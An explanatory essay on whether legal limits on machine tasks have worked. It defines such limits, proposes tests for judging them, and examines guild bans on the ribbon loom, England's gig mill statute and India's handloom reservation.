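# Have legal limits on which tasks machines may perform ever worked?

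## What a task limit is and how to tell whether one worked

A task limit is a binding rule, in law or in a contract, that forbids machines from doing a given task or requires a person to do it or be present. For example, the US federal regulation *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (eCFR, 2024), whose stated purpose is safety, requires most trains to run with at least two people aboard. A railroad that wants to run a train with one person must qualify for an exception or get the regulator's approval.

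Guilds and town governments in early modern Europe banned certain looms, and parliaments, trade unions and licensing boards have since written other limits on the tasks machines may perform. The newest limits concern artificial intelligence. In 2025 a handful of American states restricted the use of AI to replace people in particular jobs, including nurses in Oregon and community college teachers in Illinois, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*. Judging whether such rules work takes care, because the people who ask for them want different things and because the rules may have effects in places they do not cover.

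Governments have other ways to control machines, and a task limit is easy to confuse with them. A safety standard sets conditions on how a machine behaves, and any machine that meets the conditions may do the job. American rail regulation includes standards of this sort. Some one-person trains must carry an alerter, a device that sounds alarms when the engineer has been inactive for too long and then brakes the train, as the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) explains. A better alerter can satisfy an alerter rule, but no improvement to a machine turns one crew member into two. (The crew rule is in fact a hybrid. Its default is a task limit, but the regulator will approve a one-person train if the railroad can show that it is at least as safe, and for that railroad the rule works more like a safety standard.)

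A tax on a machine raises the cost of using it but leaves the choice to the owner. If a machine saves its owner $5 per article and the tax is $3 per article, the owner pays the tax and keeps the machine running. A ban on a product applies however people make it, so a town that outlaws fireworks outlaws hand-packed ones too. A reservation, by contrast, is a task limit that sets a product or activity aside for hand production or for a class of people. Only the machine-made version is unlawful.

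Some rules are borderline cases. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and missing persons, among others, according to the National Law Review. This technically meets the definition of a task limit, because an officer may still search a crowd for a face by eye. But the rule's aim is to restrain surveillance, not to save the work for officers.

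### Five ways the law puts people first

Will Rinehart's *Human-by-Law* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, sorts the legal privileges that people hold over machines into five groups, listed below with an example of each.

1. Who may act. An occupational license is government permission without which a person may not lawfully do a defined kind of work, and a machine cannot obtain one. North Carolina's board for land surveyors told a drone pilot to stop offering aerial maps because he had no surveyor's license. A federal appeals court sided with the board, as Fortune (2024) reported, and the Supreme Court declined the pilot's appeal in April 2026, according to Law360's *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter*.
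2. Who must be present. Rhode Island has passed a law under which grocery stores must open one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation.
3. Who decides. Software may summarize all the evidence about a patient, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis. A rule that lets a machine recommend and requires a person to make or approve the decision is a human-review rule.
4. Who controls the machine. Somebody must occupy the controls, even if that person does almost nothing in ordinary operation. Indian road law effectively excludes fully driverless cars because it requires a driver in effective control, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026).
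5. Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers in the United States have to certify their company's regulatory filings, whoever or whatever drafted them.

The groups overlap. In India, only a chartered accountant may certify a company's financial statements, though AI can prepare the figures. This rule is a licensing requirement, but it also makes a particular person responsible for any errors.

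The groups also differ in how much human work they preserve, which matters if the point of the rule is employment. A second person on a train is there for the whole trip. A certifying signature might take a few minutes, and one person could sign for the output of many machines. Rinehart calls licensing the strongest form of exclusion because a machine can never qualify by itself. That is true of a machine working alone, but the North Carolina board objected to the missing license, not to the drone. Unless lawmakers also limit the tools that license holders may use, a licensed professional can legally hand most of the work to a machine. The human part of a job can then shrink to an approval, though *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* suggests that explicit points of human approval may become more important in regulated settings as AI systems move from single decisions to whole workflows.

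### Four tests

Four tests help to judge a task limit: compliance, purpose, side effects and duration.

Compliance is how far the people and firms bound by a rule obey it. It is the easiest of the four to define but can be hard to measure, because people who break a rule tend to hide it. How easily it can be measured also depends on how the rule is written. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that regulators like simple, uniform rules partly because they are cheaper to monitor and enforce. An inspector can easily check a rule that two people must be aboard, but checking a rule that a person must "meaningfully" review each decision would require knowing what went on in the reviewer's head.

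Obedience to a rule is weak evidence that the rule achieved anything. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000), the legal scholar Kal Raustiala defined compliance as conformity between behavior and a rule, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule brings about the desired change in behavior. He was writing about treaties but meant the distinction to apply more widely. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at about the level that the industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance was nearly perfect (leaving aside later evidence that the Soviet Union falsified its figures) and the quotas changed almost nothing. After the Soviet collapse, the successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies, and therefore their pollution, had shrunk. People would likewise obey a ban on a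 machine that nobody can yet afford, without changing what they do.

A limit can also change how work is done even when many people break it. Suppose a town bans a machine that all hundred of its workshops would otherwise buy, and forty buy it anyway. Compliance is only 60 percent, but sixty workshops do by hand what machines would otherwise do.

The test of purpose is whether the rule delivered what people wanted from it, compared with what would have happened without it. The purpose of a task limit is usually jobs, safety, quality or income, and each needs its own measure. The measure for jobs is the number of people doing the work, and the measure for income is what they earn. These can move in opposite directions, since a rule that keeps newcomers out may raise pay in a shrinking trade. Safety can be measured by something like accidents per mile, and quality by some record of bad goods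 or botched treatment.

Lawmakers seldom make it easy to check later whether a rule worked. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, reports that fewer than half of its members build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into their rules. Anyone judging an old rule therefore has to infer its purpose from preambles, petitions and speeches, which may not be candid.

Yandle's essay is the classic account of why. Its title refers to American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists openly supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, also supported them, because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. Yandle argued that durable regulation often has both kinds of backer, and that industry and labor want regulators to protect them "from competition, from technological change, and from losses that threaten profits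 and jobs." Citizens are left with the impression that the only goal is the public interest.

The argument is useful, but a group's gain from a rule does not show that the rule's public reason is false. For example, BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, called the court ruling that upheld the train crew rule a victory for railroad safety, while the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group for taxpayers, wrote in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that the government had issued the rule "under the guise of safety." Both could be partly right. Sometimes a rule's backers are open about having several aims. When Rhode Island's checkout law passed, UFCW (2026), the grocery workers' union, described it as a win for shoppers and workers, and complained that its members had too many machines to watch. One way to identify the main purpose is to ask what would make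 supporters drop the rule. If clear proof that the machine is safe would not change their minds, safety was probably not their main reason. Where the stated and real purposes differ, the rule should be judged against each, because it may meet one and fail the other.

Side effects are whatever else the rule causes, wanted or not. In Yandle's example, which is not about task limits, American cars got catalytic converters to cut pollution, and the converters needed unleaded gasoline, which cost more. Some drivers used leaded gasoline to save money, which ruined the converters and left more pollution than slightly modifying the engines would have. For task limits, the obvious side effects to check for are changes in the product's price, work moving elsewhere and delays in adopting better methods. Side effects can also be good, as when a person whose job a rule protected turns out to be useful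 in an emergency.

Duration is how long the rule lasted and what ended it. Raustiala warns against judging from a single moment, since the former Soviet states would probably start polluting again once their economies recovered. The same caution applies to machines, which tend to get cheaper. A limit that costs employers little in its first year may cost them a great deal in its twentieth, and no one learns whether it holds until then. Yandle lists some of the things that undo a regulation: new technology that turns the protection into a handicap for the protected firms, shifts in population, changes in the price of labor or materials, and new information about who is paying. A useless rule can last a long time if few people bother to oppose it, and a short-lived rule can still succeed. If the aim was to let one generation of workers reach retirement, twenty years might be enough.

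### Displacement and relabeling

A rule can fail even if everyone obeys it, because the work can move to where the rule doesn't apply. Suppose Northtown and Southtown each have 100 brushmakers and buy 1,000 brushes a week. A brushmaker working by hand makes 10 brushes a week and earns $100, so a brush costs $10, ignoring materials. Then a new machine lets one worker make 20 brushes a week, which halves the cost to $5. If both towns allow the machine and people buy no more brushes than before, each town will need only 50 brushmakers.

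Northtown bans the machine to save those 50 jobs, and Southtown allows it. Carrying a brush from one town to the other costs $1, so a Southtown brush sells in Northtown for $6, while a local one sells for $10. Northtown's shoppers switch to Southtown brushes. Southtown now makes all 2,000 brushes with 100 workers, and Northtown has no brushmakers at all. Everyone in Northtown has obeyed the ban, but the town has also lost the 50 jobs it would have kept by allowing the machine. This is called displacement, the movement of work to a place, firm or product that the rule does not cover.

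The result depends on the cost of shipping. If shipping cost $6 a brush instead of $1, a Southtown brush would cost $11 in Northtown and nobody there would buy it. Northtown would then keep all 100 brushmakers, 50 more than with the machine. Its residents would pay $5 extra on each of 1,000 brushes, or $5,000 a week. That is $100 for each job saved, the same as a brushmaker's wage. Whether this is worth the money is a political question, but the ban would achieve its purpose.

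The other way around a rule is relabeling, which means describing the same activity or machine as something else. Suppose carriage costs $6, so the ban is holding, and the ordinance forbids "brush machines." A Northtown workshop with ten workers buys the machine, adds a hand lever and registers it as a "bristle press." Its costs fall to $5 a brush, against its neighbors' $9, so it can undercut them. Its ten workers now make 200 brushes a week instead of 100, and ten hand brushmakers elsewhere in town lose their customers. Once 50 workers are using presses, they make every brush the town buys and the hand trade is gone. The town's inspector has still found no brush machines, because they are registered as presses.

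Both ways of escaping a task limit depend on what its definitions leave out. Rhode Island's checkout law applies to grocery stores and allows exemptions, according to the law firm Littler, while two local ordinances the firm describes also cover drugstores. A Rhode Island customer who finds the grocery line too long can buy milk at a drugstore, and a shop that sells a bit of everything has a reason to argue that it isn't a grocery store.

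### Comparing places with and without a rule

The tests of purpose and side effects both depend on what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. Comparing the same place before and after the rule is not enough, because outcomes may change for other reasons. *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014), by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, makes this point about the procedures governments use to write regulations, and says it takes careful research to pinpoint the effect of any one of them.

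One way to do that research is with a natural experiment, which compares places that adopted a rule with otherwise similar places that did not. The second group shows roughly what would have happened in the first without the rule. Suppose two valleys, too far apart to trade, each have 100 weavers, and one bans a new loom. Ten years later, the valley with the ban has 80 weavers and the valley that allowed the loom has 50. The first lost 20 weavers and the second lost 50, so the best estimate is that the ban saved 30 jobs, though it would look like a failure if we saw only the first valley. Economists call this calculation difference in differences.

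The estimate assumes that the two valleys would have followed the same path if neither had passed a ban, which may well be false. Places do not adopt rules at random, and in a town where weavers were strong enough to win a ban, weaving may already have been doing better than elsewhere, or it may have been in more trouble.

Displacement causes a different problem. In the first version of the brush example, Northtown went from 100 brushmakers to none while Southtown stayed at 100, so comparing the towns would suggest that Northtown lost 100 jobs to the ban. It lost only 50 to the ban, because without it Northtown would have had 50 brushmakers. The comparison doubles the loss because Southtown's figure includes the 50 jobs that the ban sent there. A researcher can avoid this by picking a comparison town too far away to have taken the work, but distant towns tend to differ in other ways.

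## Guild and state bans on the ribbon loom and the gig mill

A guild was an association of the masters in one trade, usually in one town. The authorities gave them the sole right to practice that trade there. Guild officers inspected workshops, and town or state courts fined people who broke the guild's rules and closed down outsiders who competed with its members.

Few machines met as much guild opposition as the ribbon loom, also called the Dutch loom or engine loom. Silk ribbon was a big trade in the seventeenth century, because people fastened and trimmed their clothes with it and the fashion for knee breeches created a mass demand for garters. On an ordinary hand loom, a weaver made one ribbon at a time, passing a shuttle (which carries the crosswise thread) back and forth between the lengthwise threads. The ribbon loom held many sets of lengthwise threads side by side, each with its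 own shuttle, and the weaver moved all the shuttles together with a lever.

One person could weave up to sixteen ribbons at once on a ribbon loom, according to Burghartz's *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, a history of Basel. Output rose by less, to up to eight times that of a hand loom, according to the economic historian S. R. Epstein's *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998). At that rate, a town that kept buying the same amount of ribbon would need one weaver for every eight it had employed.

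### From Danzig to the imperial bans

The first known ban on the ribbon loom came in Danzig, now Gdańsk in Poland, around 1579, though the evidence for it is thin. In the best-known account, which Karl Marx repeated in *Capital*, the mayor had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned, but this may be a legend. The loom reappeared within a generation. The Dutch province of Holland granted a patent for it in 1604, and it reached London around 1614. Epstein uses this sequence as his example of an invention that survived local opposition.

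Dutch authorities tightly restricted the use of the ribbon loom and forbade its export. In London, the loom divided the Weavers' Company, the weavers' guild. Silk dealers, wholesalers and richer master weavers brought the looms in, while small masters and journeymen (trained workers who had not become masters) opposed them. In August 1675, crowds of weavers spent several days breaking into houses in and around London and destroying the looms. They did not get the machine banned, and English ribbon makers kept using it. Coventry later became one of the main ribbon towns of Europe.

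The widest bans came from the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of states and cities that covered most of central Europe. An imperial decree of 1685 forbade the sale of goods made on engine looms, and in 1719 the braid makers of Augsburg won a renewal of the ban on importing such goods. Most other European governments also blocked the cheap ribbons that Basel and the Netherlands made on these looms, according to the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie in *The Economics of Guilds* (2014).

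These decrees were reservations, since they allowed a ribbon woven by itself but banned a similar one woven alongside fifteen others. Such a rule is hard to enforce once the goods have left the workshop, because an inspector at a fair sees the ribbon and not the loom. Officials could go by the place of origin instead, since Basel's methods were known, but then the ban depended on every trading city in the Empire being willing to turn Basel's merchants away.

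### What Basel gained

The ribbon loom reached Basel in violation of the Dutch export ban. Early in 1667 Emanuel Hoffmann returned from a stay with relatives in Amsterdam, bringing a loom smuggled out of Haarlem. Three years later the city had 22 of them.

Basel's guild ribbon weavers complained about the ribbon loom in 1670. They feared the competition, and also that the Empire, where buyers already called Basel ribbons botched work, would shut out everything the city made. The merchants who owned the looms offered to pay an export duty on the ribbons. On the advice of a new board of merchants, the city council allowed the looms but, as a concession to the guild, barred merchants from running them inside the city walls. The merchants placed them a few miles away, in surrounding villages that the city also ruled, where country people wove for low pay with silk and looms that the merchants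 supplied.

By 1690 Basel had 222 ribbon looms, and in 1786 it had 2,206. If each did the work of eight hand looms, Epstein's upper figure, they could replace about 1,800 hand looms in 1690 and more than 17,000 in 1786. Much of their output went to places where local weavers were forbidden to use the machine.

Ribbon was light and expensive, so freight added little to its price. A German town that banned the loom could protect its weavers only by keeping foreign ribbon out as well, and the imperial decrees were an attempt to do that for every town at once.

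In 1719 the board of Basel's merchants predicted that the imperial ban would end the industry and that several thousand people in the city and its villages would starve. Diplomacy at the imperial court in Vienna achieved little. Basel then reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that preserved its merchants' access to the Frankfurt trade fair, which was vital to them. Frankfurt's cooperation alone greatly weakened a ban that nominally covered the whole Empire.

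It is hard to say whether the bans harmed Basel's trade. The number of looms grew tenfold between 1670 and 1690, a period that includes the first decree, and Burghartz dates Basel's rise to market leader in the Empire to the decade of that decree. The city's trade then hardly grew until 1720. The bans may have contributed to this, but Europe was also at war for most of those years. From the 1740s foreign sales rose quickly.

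The bans did little for the people who had asked for them. Ulrich Pfister's chapter in *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy* (2008), which Epstein edited with the historian Maarten Prak, covers the decline of guild ribbon making in Augsburg, whose braid makers had won the renewal of 1719. The new ribbon industry grew in places like Basel and the Rhineland town of Krefeld, where it operated outside the guilds.

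Prussia eventually stopped opposing the ribbon loom. Its guilds of ribbon and braid makers held the sole right to weave ribbon, but they used ordinary looms and could not compete with cheaper Swiss and Dutch ribbon. In July 1749 Frederick II gave guild members permission to install ribbon looms "as used in Switzerland," including in his lands inside the Empire. He also ordered the guilds to stop treating people who worked on them as dishonorable. That order suggests how guilds had enforced the rule without inspectors. A journeyman who had worked on a forbidden loom risked finding no master who would employ him.

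By then Basel, which had started with a smuggled loom, was trying to keep the machine to itself. It banned the export of looms from its countryside in 1722 and barred its industrial workers from taking jobs abroad in 1737. Weavers left anyway and helped to run ribbon looms in Marseille and Nîmes. The authorities jailed Marx von Känel for working for a rival firm in Aarau, but he escaped, and in 1762 Empress Maria Theresa granted him a privilege for a ribbon factory outside Vienna. By the end of the century ribbon weaving was Vienna's leading trade.

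Basel's success also did not mean that its weavers did well. The jobs had moved to Basel's territory, but guild weavers did not get them. By the late eighteenth century thousands of home workers wove for about twenty merchants, and much of the city's population had gained little or no purchasing power.

In the same industry, Basel's guild of silk dyers did keep its exclusive right to dye the merchants' silk. For decades the merchants complained that the dyers could not produce fashionable colors such as a deep red called ponceau, and they sent much of their yarn to be dyed in Zurich, Bern, Italy and Holland. In 1745 the council forbade the merchants to dye for themselves. Burghartz finds no further complaints in the second half of the century. In that period the rules changed to let each master dyer employ considerably more workers, and the merchants got a say in the prices. The guild's right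 lasted partly because these changes removed the reasons for evading it. The dyers also did not have to compete with a machine that did eight people's work.

### The gig mill and the statute of Edward VI

The gig mill was used on woollen cloth after weaving. At this stage, skilled men called shearmen or clothworkers raised the nap by brushing up the loose fibers with teasels, the prickly heads of a plant, and then cut the fibers level with heavy shears. In a gig mill, a turning cylinder set with teasels did the raising.

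Parliament banned gig mills in an act of 1551–52, under Edward VI, with the stated purpose of protecting quality. According to the preamble, the mills damaged the reputation of English cloth because they made it "deceitfully." The ban lasted more than 250 years but failed to get rid of the machine. In the early eighteenth century, clothiers (the employers who bought the wool and paid for each stage of the work) were using it in both Wiltshire and Gloucestershire on coarse white cloth for export, according to the Victoria County History's *Textile industries since 1550* (1959).

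Other cloth laws of the period show why such a ban would be weak. An act of 1555 limited how many looms a country master could keep. In 1576, after an informer pursued several country clothiers, the government exempted Wiltshire, Gloucestershire and Somerset because enforcement would have put people out of work. In the countryside, the official searchers who inspected finished cloth soon fell under the influence of the clothiers they were checking. When the crown sent a commissioner named Anthony Wither to Wiltshire in 1631 to make the searchers do their duty, he quarreled with the local magistrates and was held for a time in the Fleet Prison for insulting remarks about their chairman.

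Local opposition was more effective than the statute at stopping gig mills. When William Everett, a wealthy clothier at Horningsham in Wiltshire, tried to set one up in 1767, a mob quickly destroyed it.

In the 1790s Gloucestershire clothiers began to use the gig mill on fine cloth, and their workers did not interfere. The machine gave a better finish, so Wiltshire lost trade. Wiltshire clothiers began to adopt it during the depression that followed the peace negotiations of 1801. By 1802 they had set up a few machines, and the clothworkers fought back in court and by force. After a mill at Littleton was burned that summer, a court sentenced Thomas Helliker, a teenage apprentice, to hang.

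The same act of Parliament covered both counties, so the statute cannot explain why one raised its fine cloth by machine and the other by hand. The threat from the workers explains much of the difference, but probably not all of it. Many Wiltshire clothiers made medleys, cloth woven from wool that had already been dyed and mixed, and the gig mill was hard to use on such fine cloth without practice on tougher cloth that was dyed after weaving. Some clothiers avoided trouble at home by sending their medleys away for machine dressing, and the results were sometimes poor. Wiltshire's clothworkers lost that work almost as surely as if the machines had been in the county.

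The clothworkers had more to lose than most textile workers. In 1803 they earned about 12 shillings a week, while weavers on broad looms reported between 7 shillings and sixpence and 10 shillings. The Victoria County History attributes the gap to the clothworkers' control over who could enter the trade. In 1788, for example, they drew up rules limiting the number of apprentices and sent threatening letters to masters who ignored the rules.

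### Were they the same machines?

The old act now mattered more than it had for generations because it appeared to make the new machines illegal. Employers argued that it did not apply because the gig mill of 1551 was a different machine for a different job. The wording gave them some support, since the act describes gig mills as being for the "perching and burling" of cloth. Perching meant hanging cloth over a bar to examine it, and burling meant picking out knots, so neither was the same as raising the nap.

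The workers' answer was that a gig mill was a gig mill. History was largely on their side. The machine had never wholly disappeared since the ban, and clothiers in the early eighteenth century were raising nap with it under the same name. But a court reads the text of a statute, and this one described the machine partly by its use. The clothiers had not even needed to rename anything. Parliament had written its definition in the vocabulary of 1551, and over 250 years the vocabulary, the machine or both had drifted. (Relabeling usually requires somebody to do it.)

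Weavers had meanwhile started their own campaign to revive other disused laws, such as those on apprenticeship. Employers therefore had more to fear from the old statutes than the gig mill clause alone. A House of Commons committee took evidence in 1802 and 1803, and a second did so in 1806. Parliament suspended the old laws in 1803, renewed the suspension each year, and repealed them in 1809.

It took that long partly because much of the county agreed with the workers, and neither the magistrates nor the general public were keen to help the clothiers during the disturbances. The clothiers were also divided, since some of the smaller ones did not want a change that would favor the rich. The statute may therefore have been more useful to the workers as an argument in 1802 than it had ever been as a rule, because it let them present machine breaking as a defense of the law. The workers still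 lost, but the Victoria County History judges that the events of 1802 delayed dressing machinery in Wiltshire, though it is not clear by how long. One firm, J. & T. Clark, had a gig mill in 1804 but stopped dressing its own cloth in 1808, possibly because trouble had broken out again.

### Riot against statute

The fly shuttle is the best check on how much of this delay the old law caused, because no statute forbade it. The attachment let a weaver send the shuttle across the loom by pulling a cord, so one person could work a broad loom that otherwise needed two. Yorkshire weavers adopted it soon after 1760. The first recorded attempt to use it in Wiltshire, at Trowbridge in 1792, caused such a commotion that the authorities called in dragoons.

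Resistance to the fly shuttle in Wiltshire succeeded for quite a while. In 1803 most weavers there had never seen one. A few looms around Chippenham had it, as did a factory at Malmesbury that a clothier from Bradford-on-Avon had opened in 1790, well away from the cloth district, so that he could use machinery undisturbed. The shuttle probably came into general use only in the later years of the Napoleonic Wars, when weavers were scarce. Even after that, crowds rioted against it in Bradford in 1816 and attacked looms in Bradford and three other places in 1822, when some employers were trying to cut wages.

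The fly shuttle, though legal, took about twenty years to spread in Wiltshire after the first attempt to introduce it, while the illegal gig mill was used on coarse cloth for much of the time that the ban was in force. In Wiltshire, at least, fear of a crowd delayed machines more effectively than an act of Parliament did. Measuring Wiltshire's lag against Yorkshire, which gives a figure closer to fifty years, would overstate the effect of the riots, because nobody is known to have tried the fly shuttle in Wiltshire before 1792.

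Riots did not always work either. In 1791 a crowd in Bradford burned a machine for scribbling, the first rough combing of the wool, which men did in workshops. Resistance seems to have ended after that, and fifteen years later clothiers spoke of scribbling machines as long established. Spinning machines met violence at Shepton Mallet in Somerset in 1776, but they spread through the area in the late 1780s without disturbance, even though they destroyed far more work. The spinners were mostly women scattered across the countryside, with no means of making themselves heard. Landowners and parish officers, who had to pay for poor relief, did protest, and in 1793 they offered the clothiers a subsidy to keep sending wool to the villages for spinning.

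The delay to the fly shuttle did Wiltshire surprisingly little harm. Its makers of the finest cloth prospered through the 1790s because the French Revolution had removed a major competitor. Machine spinning produced more yarn, which made more work for weavers, and scribblers who had lost their jobs could turn to weaving. But the delay did not obviously make weavers better off. The usual rate for weaving a yard of the finest cloth was 1 shilling and threepence after 1738 and the same at the end of the century, although the cost of living had risen greatly. Keeping out a device that halved the number of people needed to work a broad loom may well have preserved jobs for a time, but it did not protect pay.

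The gig mill was a different matter, because Gloucestershire had it. Cloth raised by machine there competed directly with Wiltshire's, and it looked better.

### Epstein and Ogilvie on guilds and invention

Historians have long argued about whether guilds held back technology, and the opposing views of Epstein and Ogilvie are the most useful for judging these machines.

Epstein argues that guild opposition to new machines was local, poorly enforced and sometimes reasonable. In seventeenth-century London, a city of almost half a million people, the coopers' guild inspected no more than thirty workshops every three months. In Vienna in 1736, fewer than a third of the more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. Inspectors mostly judged the finished product, so a master could change how he made it without their knowing. Guilds were also divided over machines that saved labor. Poorer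 masters, whose only capital was their skill, tended to oppose them, while richer masters wanted them, and the outcome depended on politics. Epstein finds that town councils were more inclined to side with the small masters when a new machine arrived during a slump. If one guild refused an invention, another was likely to adopt it.

He also argues that some refusals were justified. Makers of high-quality cloth in the thirteenth century resisted the fulling mill, which pounded woven cloth to thicken it. The early mills damaged good fabric, and the opposition faded once the mills improved. Historians used to dismiss this resistance as obscurantism.

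Ogilvie thinks this is far too lenient on the guilds. Her first point is that a rule does harm even when it is often broken. Some people obey it, and those who break it work on the black market, where they risk fines and prosecution. These risks, and the expense of moving to a freer town, stop people who were only just willing to try the new method.

In *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, Ogilvie calls the argument that bans protected quality absurd. If a machine visibly spoils cloth, customers will refuse the cloth and no ban is necessary. If it makes cloth that is slightly worse but cheaper, and customers want it, the ban hurts them. The historian Reinhold Reith had suggested that the benefits of the ribbon loom were mostly exaggerated. Ogilvie replies that craftsmen would not have been so eager to adopt a useless machine, and guilds would not have spent money fighting it.

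Ogilvie's positive evidence consists of comparisons. In 1782, small guild-free areas of Normandy held 85 percent of its cotton manufacturing and all of several other industries, including woollens, paper and glass. The Dutch city of Leiden limited or banned textile guilds and introduced hundreds of new fabrics between 1580 and 1797. In England, factory machinery arrived first in towns without guilds, such as Manchester and Birmingham. In German-speaking Europe, it came first to the Rhineland, where businessmen could get around a guild by obtaining a permit from a neighbouring state, and to Saxony, whose rulers had weakened the guilds. Ogilvie grants that guilds sometimes adopted or even pioneered new methods, but concludes that on balance they hindered innovation.

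Guilds may, however, have survived in places already falling behind, and Epstein thinks guild conservatism was more often a symptom of economic decline than its cause. The Normandy figure also partly reflects displacement, since manufacturers went to the free areas because of the guilds. It does show that the rules were strict enough to be worth moving to avoid.

The history of the ribbon loom supports Epstein's argument about the survival of inventions. No ban stopped the loom for long across Europe, and the bans that held at all did so because a government backed them. Basel's guild weavers asked for a ban and got only a partial one, while Augsburg's braid makers had the emperor's support. Epstein's point about undetected changes in method fits less well. A ribbon loom from 1776 in the Historisches Museum Basel is two meters high and nearly two and a half wide, too large for an inspector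 to miss. People evaded the bans by using the loom elsewhere and selling the ribbon at fairs.

Ogilvie is surely right that the loom was useful, since Basel's merchants would not have put more than two thousand looms into the villages if it had brought no gains. The loom's history also fits her claim that local harm can last. Prussia's ribbon makers were still weaving on ordinary looms about 145 years after the Dutch patent, under rules that limited competition among them but did not protect them from Basel. Pfister, writing in Epstein and Prak's collection, complicates this a little by pointing out that guild training supplied skilled people who helped the loom spread, even where guild members resisted it.

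Both views can be true of the ribbon loom, because they answer different questions. Epstein mostly asks whether Europe ended up with the loom, while Ogilvie asks what happened to the places that refused it and to everyone there who would have used it or bought its ribbon.

The gig mill is a test of the argument that bans protected quality, since the act of 1551–52 gave quality as its reason. The early machines may have damaged good cloth, and for a long time clothiers used them mainly on the coarse kind. Ogilvie's reply that customers would refuse bad cloth is a little too quick here, because English cloth was sold through London to buyers all over Europe, and one clothier's hidden defects could harm the reputation of others. But by the 1790s the quality argument no longer held. Gloucestershire's machines gave the better finish and the difficulty with medleys could be overcome with practice,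 yet the ban was still law.

In other respects the gig mill is weak evidence against guilds. Wiltshire had few guilds outside Salisbury and Devizes, and wage earners who informally controlled entry to their trade kept the machine out. Epstein reports that in 1728 state cloth inspectors in Languedoc, not guilds, destroyed machinery that artisans had devised and that was much like the gig mill. In 1732 the inspectors opposed a device very similar to the fly shuttle, which was invented in England a year later.

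## India's reservation of cloth for handlooms

India has reserved some kinds of cloth for hand weaving since 1950, and its inspectors still enforce the rule. Handloom weavers work their looms by hand or foot, usually at home in a village. Their main competitors are power looms, which run on motors and are often kept in small sheds with a few looms each. India's large textile mills compete with both.

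The government first reserved cloth for handlooms by orders under its laws on essential goods. The orders survived repeated court challenges by power loom owners, but Parliament passed a separate statute to end the litigation, according to the statement of reasons in India Code's *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* (1985). The Act came into force on March 31, 1986. It lets the central government, after hearing an advisory committee, list articles that may be made only on handlooms. Anyone already making a newly listed article on power looms gets three months to stop.

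The Act defines a handloom as any loom not worked by power, so weavers may use fairly advanced equipment. The government helps them get electronic jacquards, devices that digitally control the lengthwise threads to make patterns. PIB's *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026), a government press note, reports a 55 percent gain in daily output from these devices.

The ban covers production, not sale, so it does not stop shops from stocking cloth woven on power looms abroad. The government can also let Indian power looms make a reserved article for export when hand weavers cannot meet the demand.

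### Eleven articles

The first order under the Act, in August 1986, reserved 22 articles. According to the People's Archive of Rural India's *The Handlooms (Reservation Of Articles For Production) Act, 1985*, the government cut the list to 11 in July 1996, and an order of September 2008 sets the present classes. The present classes are sarees, dhotis (men's wrapped garments), towels, lungis (a kind of sarong), bed and furnishing fabrics, durries (flat-woven rugs), dress material, coarse wool blankets, shawls, woollen tweed, and the chaddar and mekhala, garments worn mainly in the northeast.

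Only some versions of each article are reserved, and the order has to describe them by what an inspector can see or measure in the cloth. The wording that a minister gave in Lok Sabha's *Handloom Articles* (2006), an answer to India's lower house, shows how finely it drew the lines:

- The saree was cotton or silk, with a design woven into the border, heading or body by extra threads, or with a solid colored border. Tie-and-dye sarees had a separate definition.
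- The dhoti had a border design more than 16 dents wide. (A dent is a gap in the comb that spaces the lengthwise threads.)
- The lungi was cotton or artificial silk, checked or striped, at least 110 centimeters wide, with at least 64 lengthwise threads to the inch.
- The tweed was pure wool in a checked or striped pattern, woven in one particular twill.

Clothiers and clothworkers in England argued over whether the gig mill of 1551 was the same machine as the gig mill of 1802. India's definitions are exact enough to leave little room for that kind of dispute, but a power loom owner can also see from them where the ban stops. Under the wording above, a checked lungi 108 centimeters wide could legally be woven on any loom, and so could a tweed with a little polyester in it.

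Tamil Nadu's state government gives out free sarees and dhotis at the harvest festival of Pongal. Power looms weave them, according to the Tamil newspaper Dinamalar. For the 2027 festival, the state ordered a saree with a warp (the lengthwise threads) of mixed polyester and cotton and a border of gold or silver polyester yarn (Aruloli 2026, *Shortage of Skilled Workers Hits Production of Sarees for Pongal*). This blend probably falls outside a definition that begins "made of cotton or silk," though the state could equally have chosen it for its cost. Either way, a state that enforces the reservation can buy millions of festival garments woven on the power looms that the reservation is meant to restrict.

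New finishing methods offer another way around the Act. In 2013 a member of parliament asked whether screen printing and computer-aided embroidery had made the Act redundant, and the minister said no (Lok Sabha, *Handloom Reservation Act*, 2013). But several of the Act's definitions depend on a design being woven into the cloth, so a power loom can lawfully weave a plain fabric, and a printer or embroidery machine can then add a design that looks much the same from a distance.

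### Inspections and cases

State handloom departments and central government officers inspect power loom sheds, and the central government helps ten states pay for this. An authorized officer may enter and search a manufacturer's premises, ask for the books, and seize the cloth and the loom. If nobody starts a prosecution within six months, the officer must return them. After a conviction, the court can confiscate the loom permanently.

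| Year (April to March) | Power looms inspected | Cases | Looms inspected per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 193,615 | 33 | 5,900 |
| 2012–13 | 249,344 | 72 | 3,500 |
| 2018–19 to February 2022 | 1,114,667 | 218 | 5,100 |
| 2022–23 | 188,642 | 53 | 3,600 |
| 2023–24 | 384,860 | 98 | 3,900 |
| 2024–25 | 397,777 | 57 | 7,000 |
| 2025–26 (part) | 205,282 | 34 | 6,000 |

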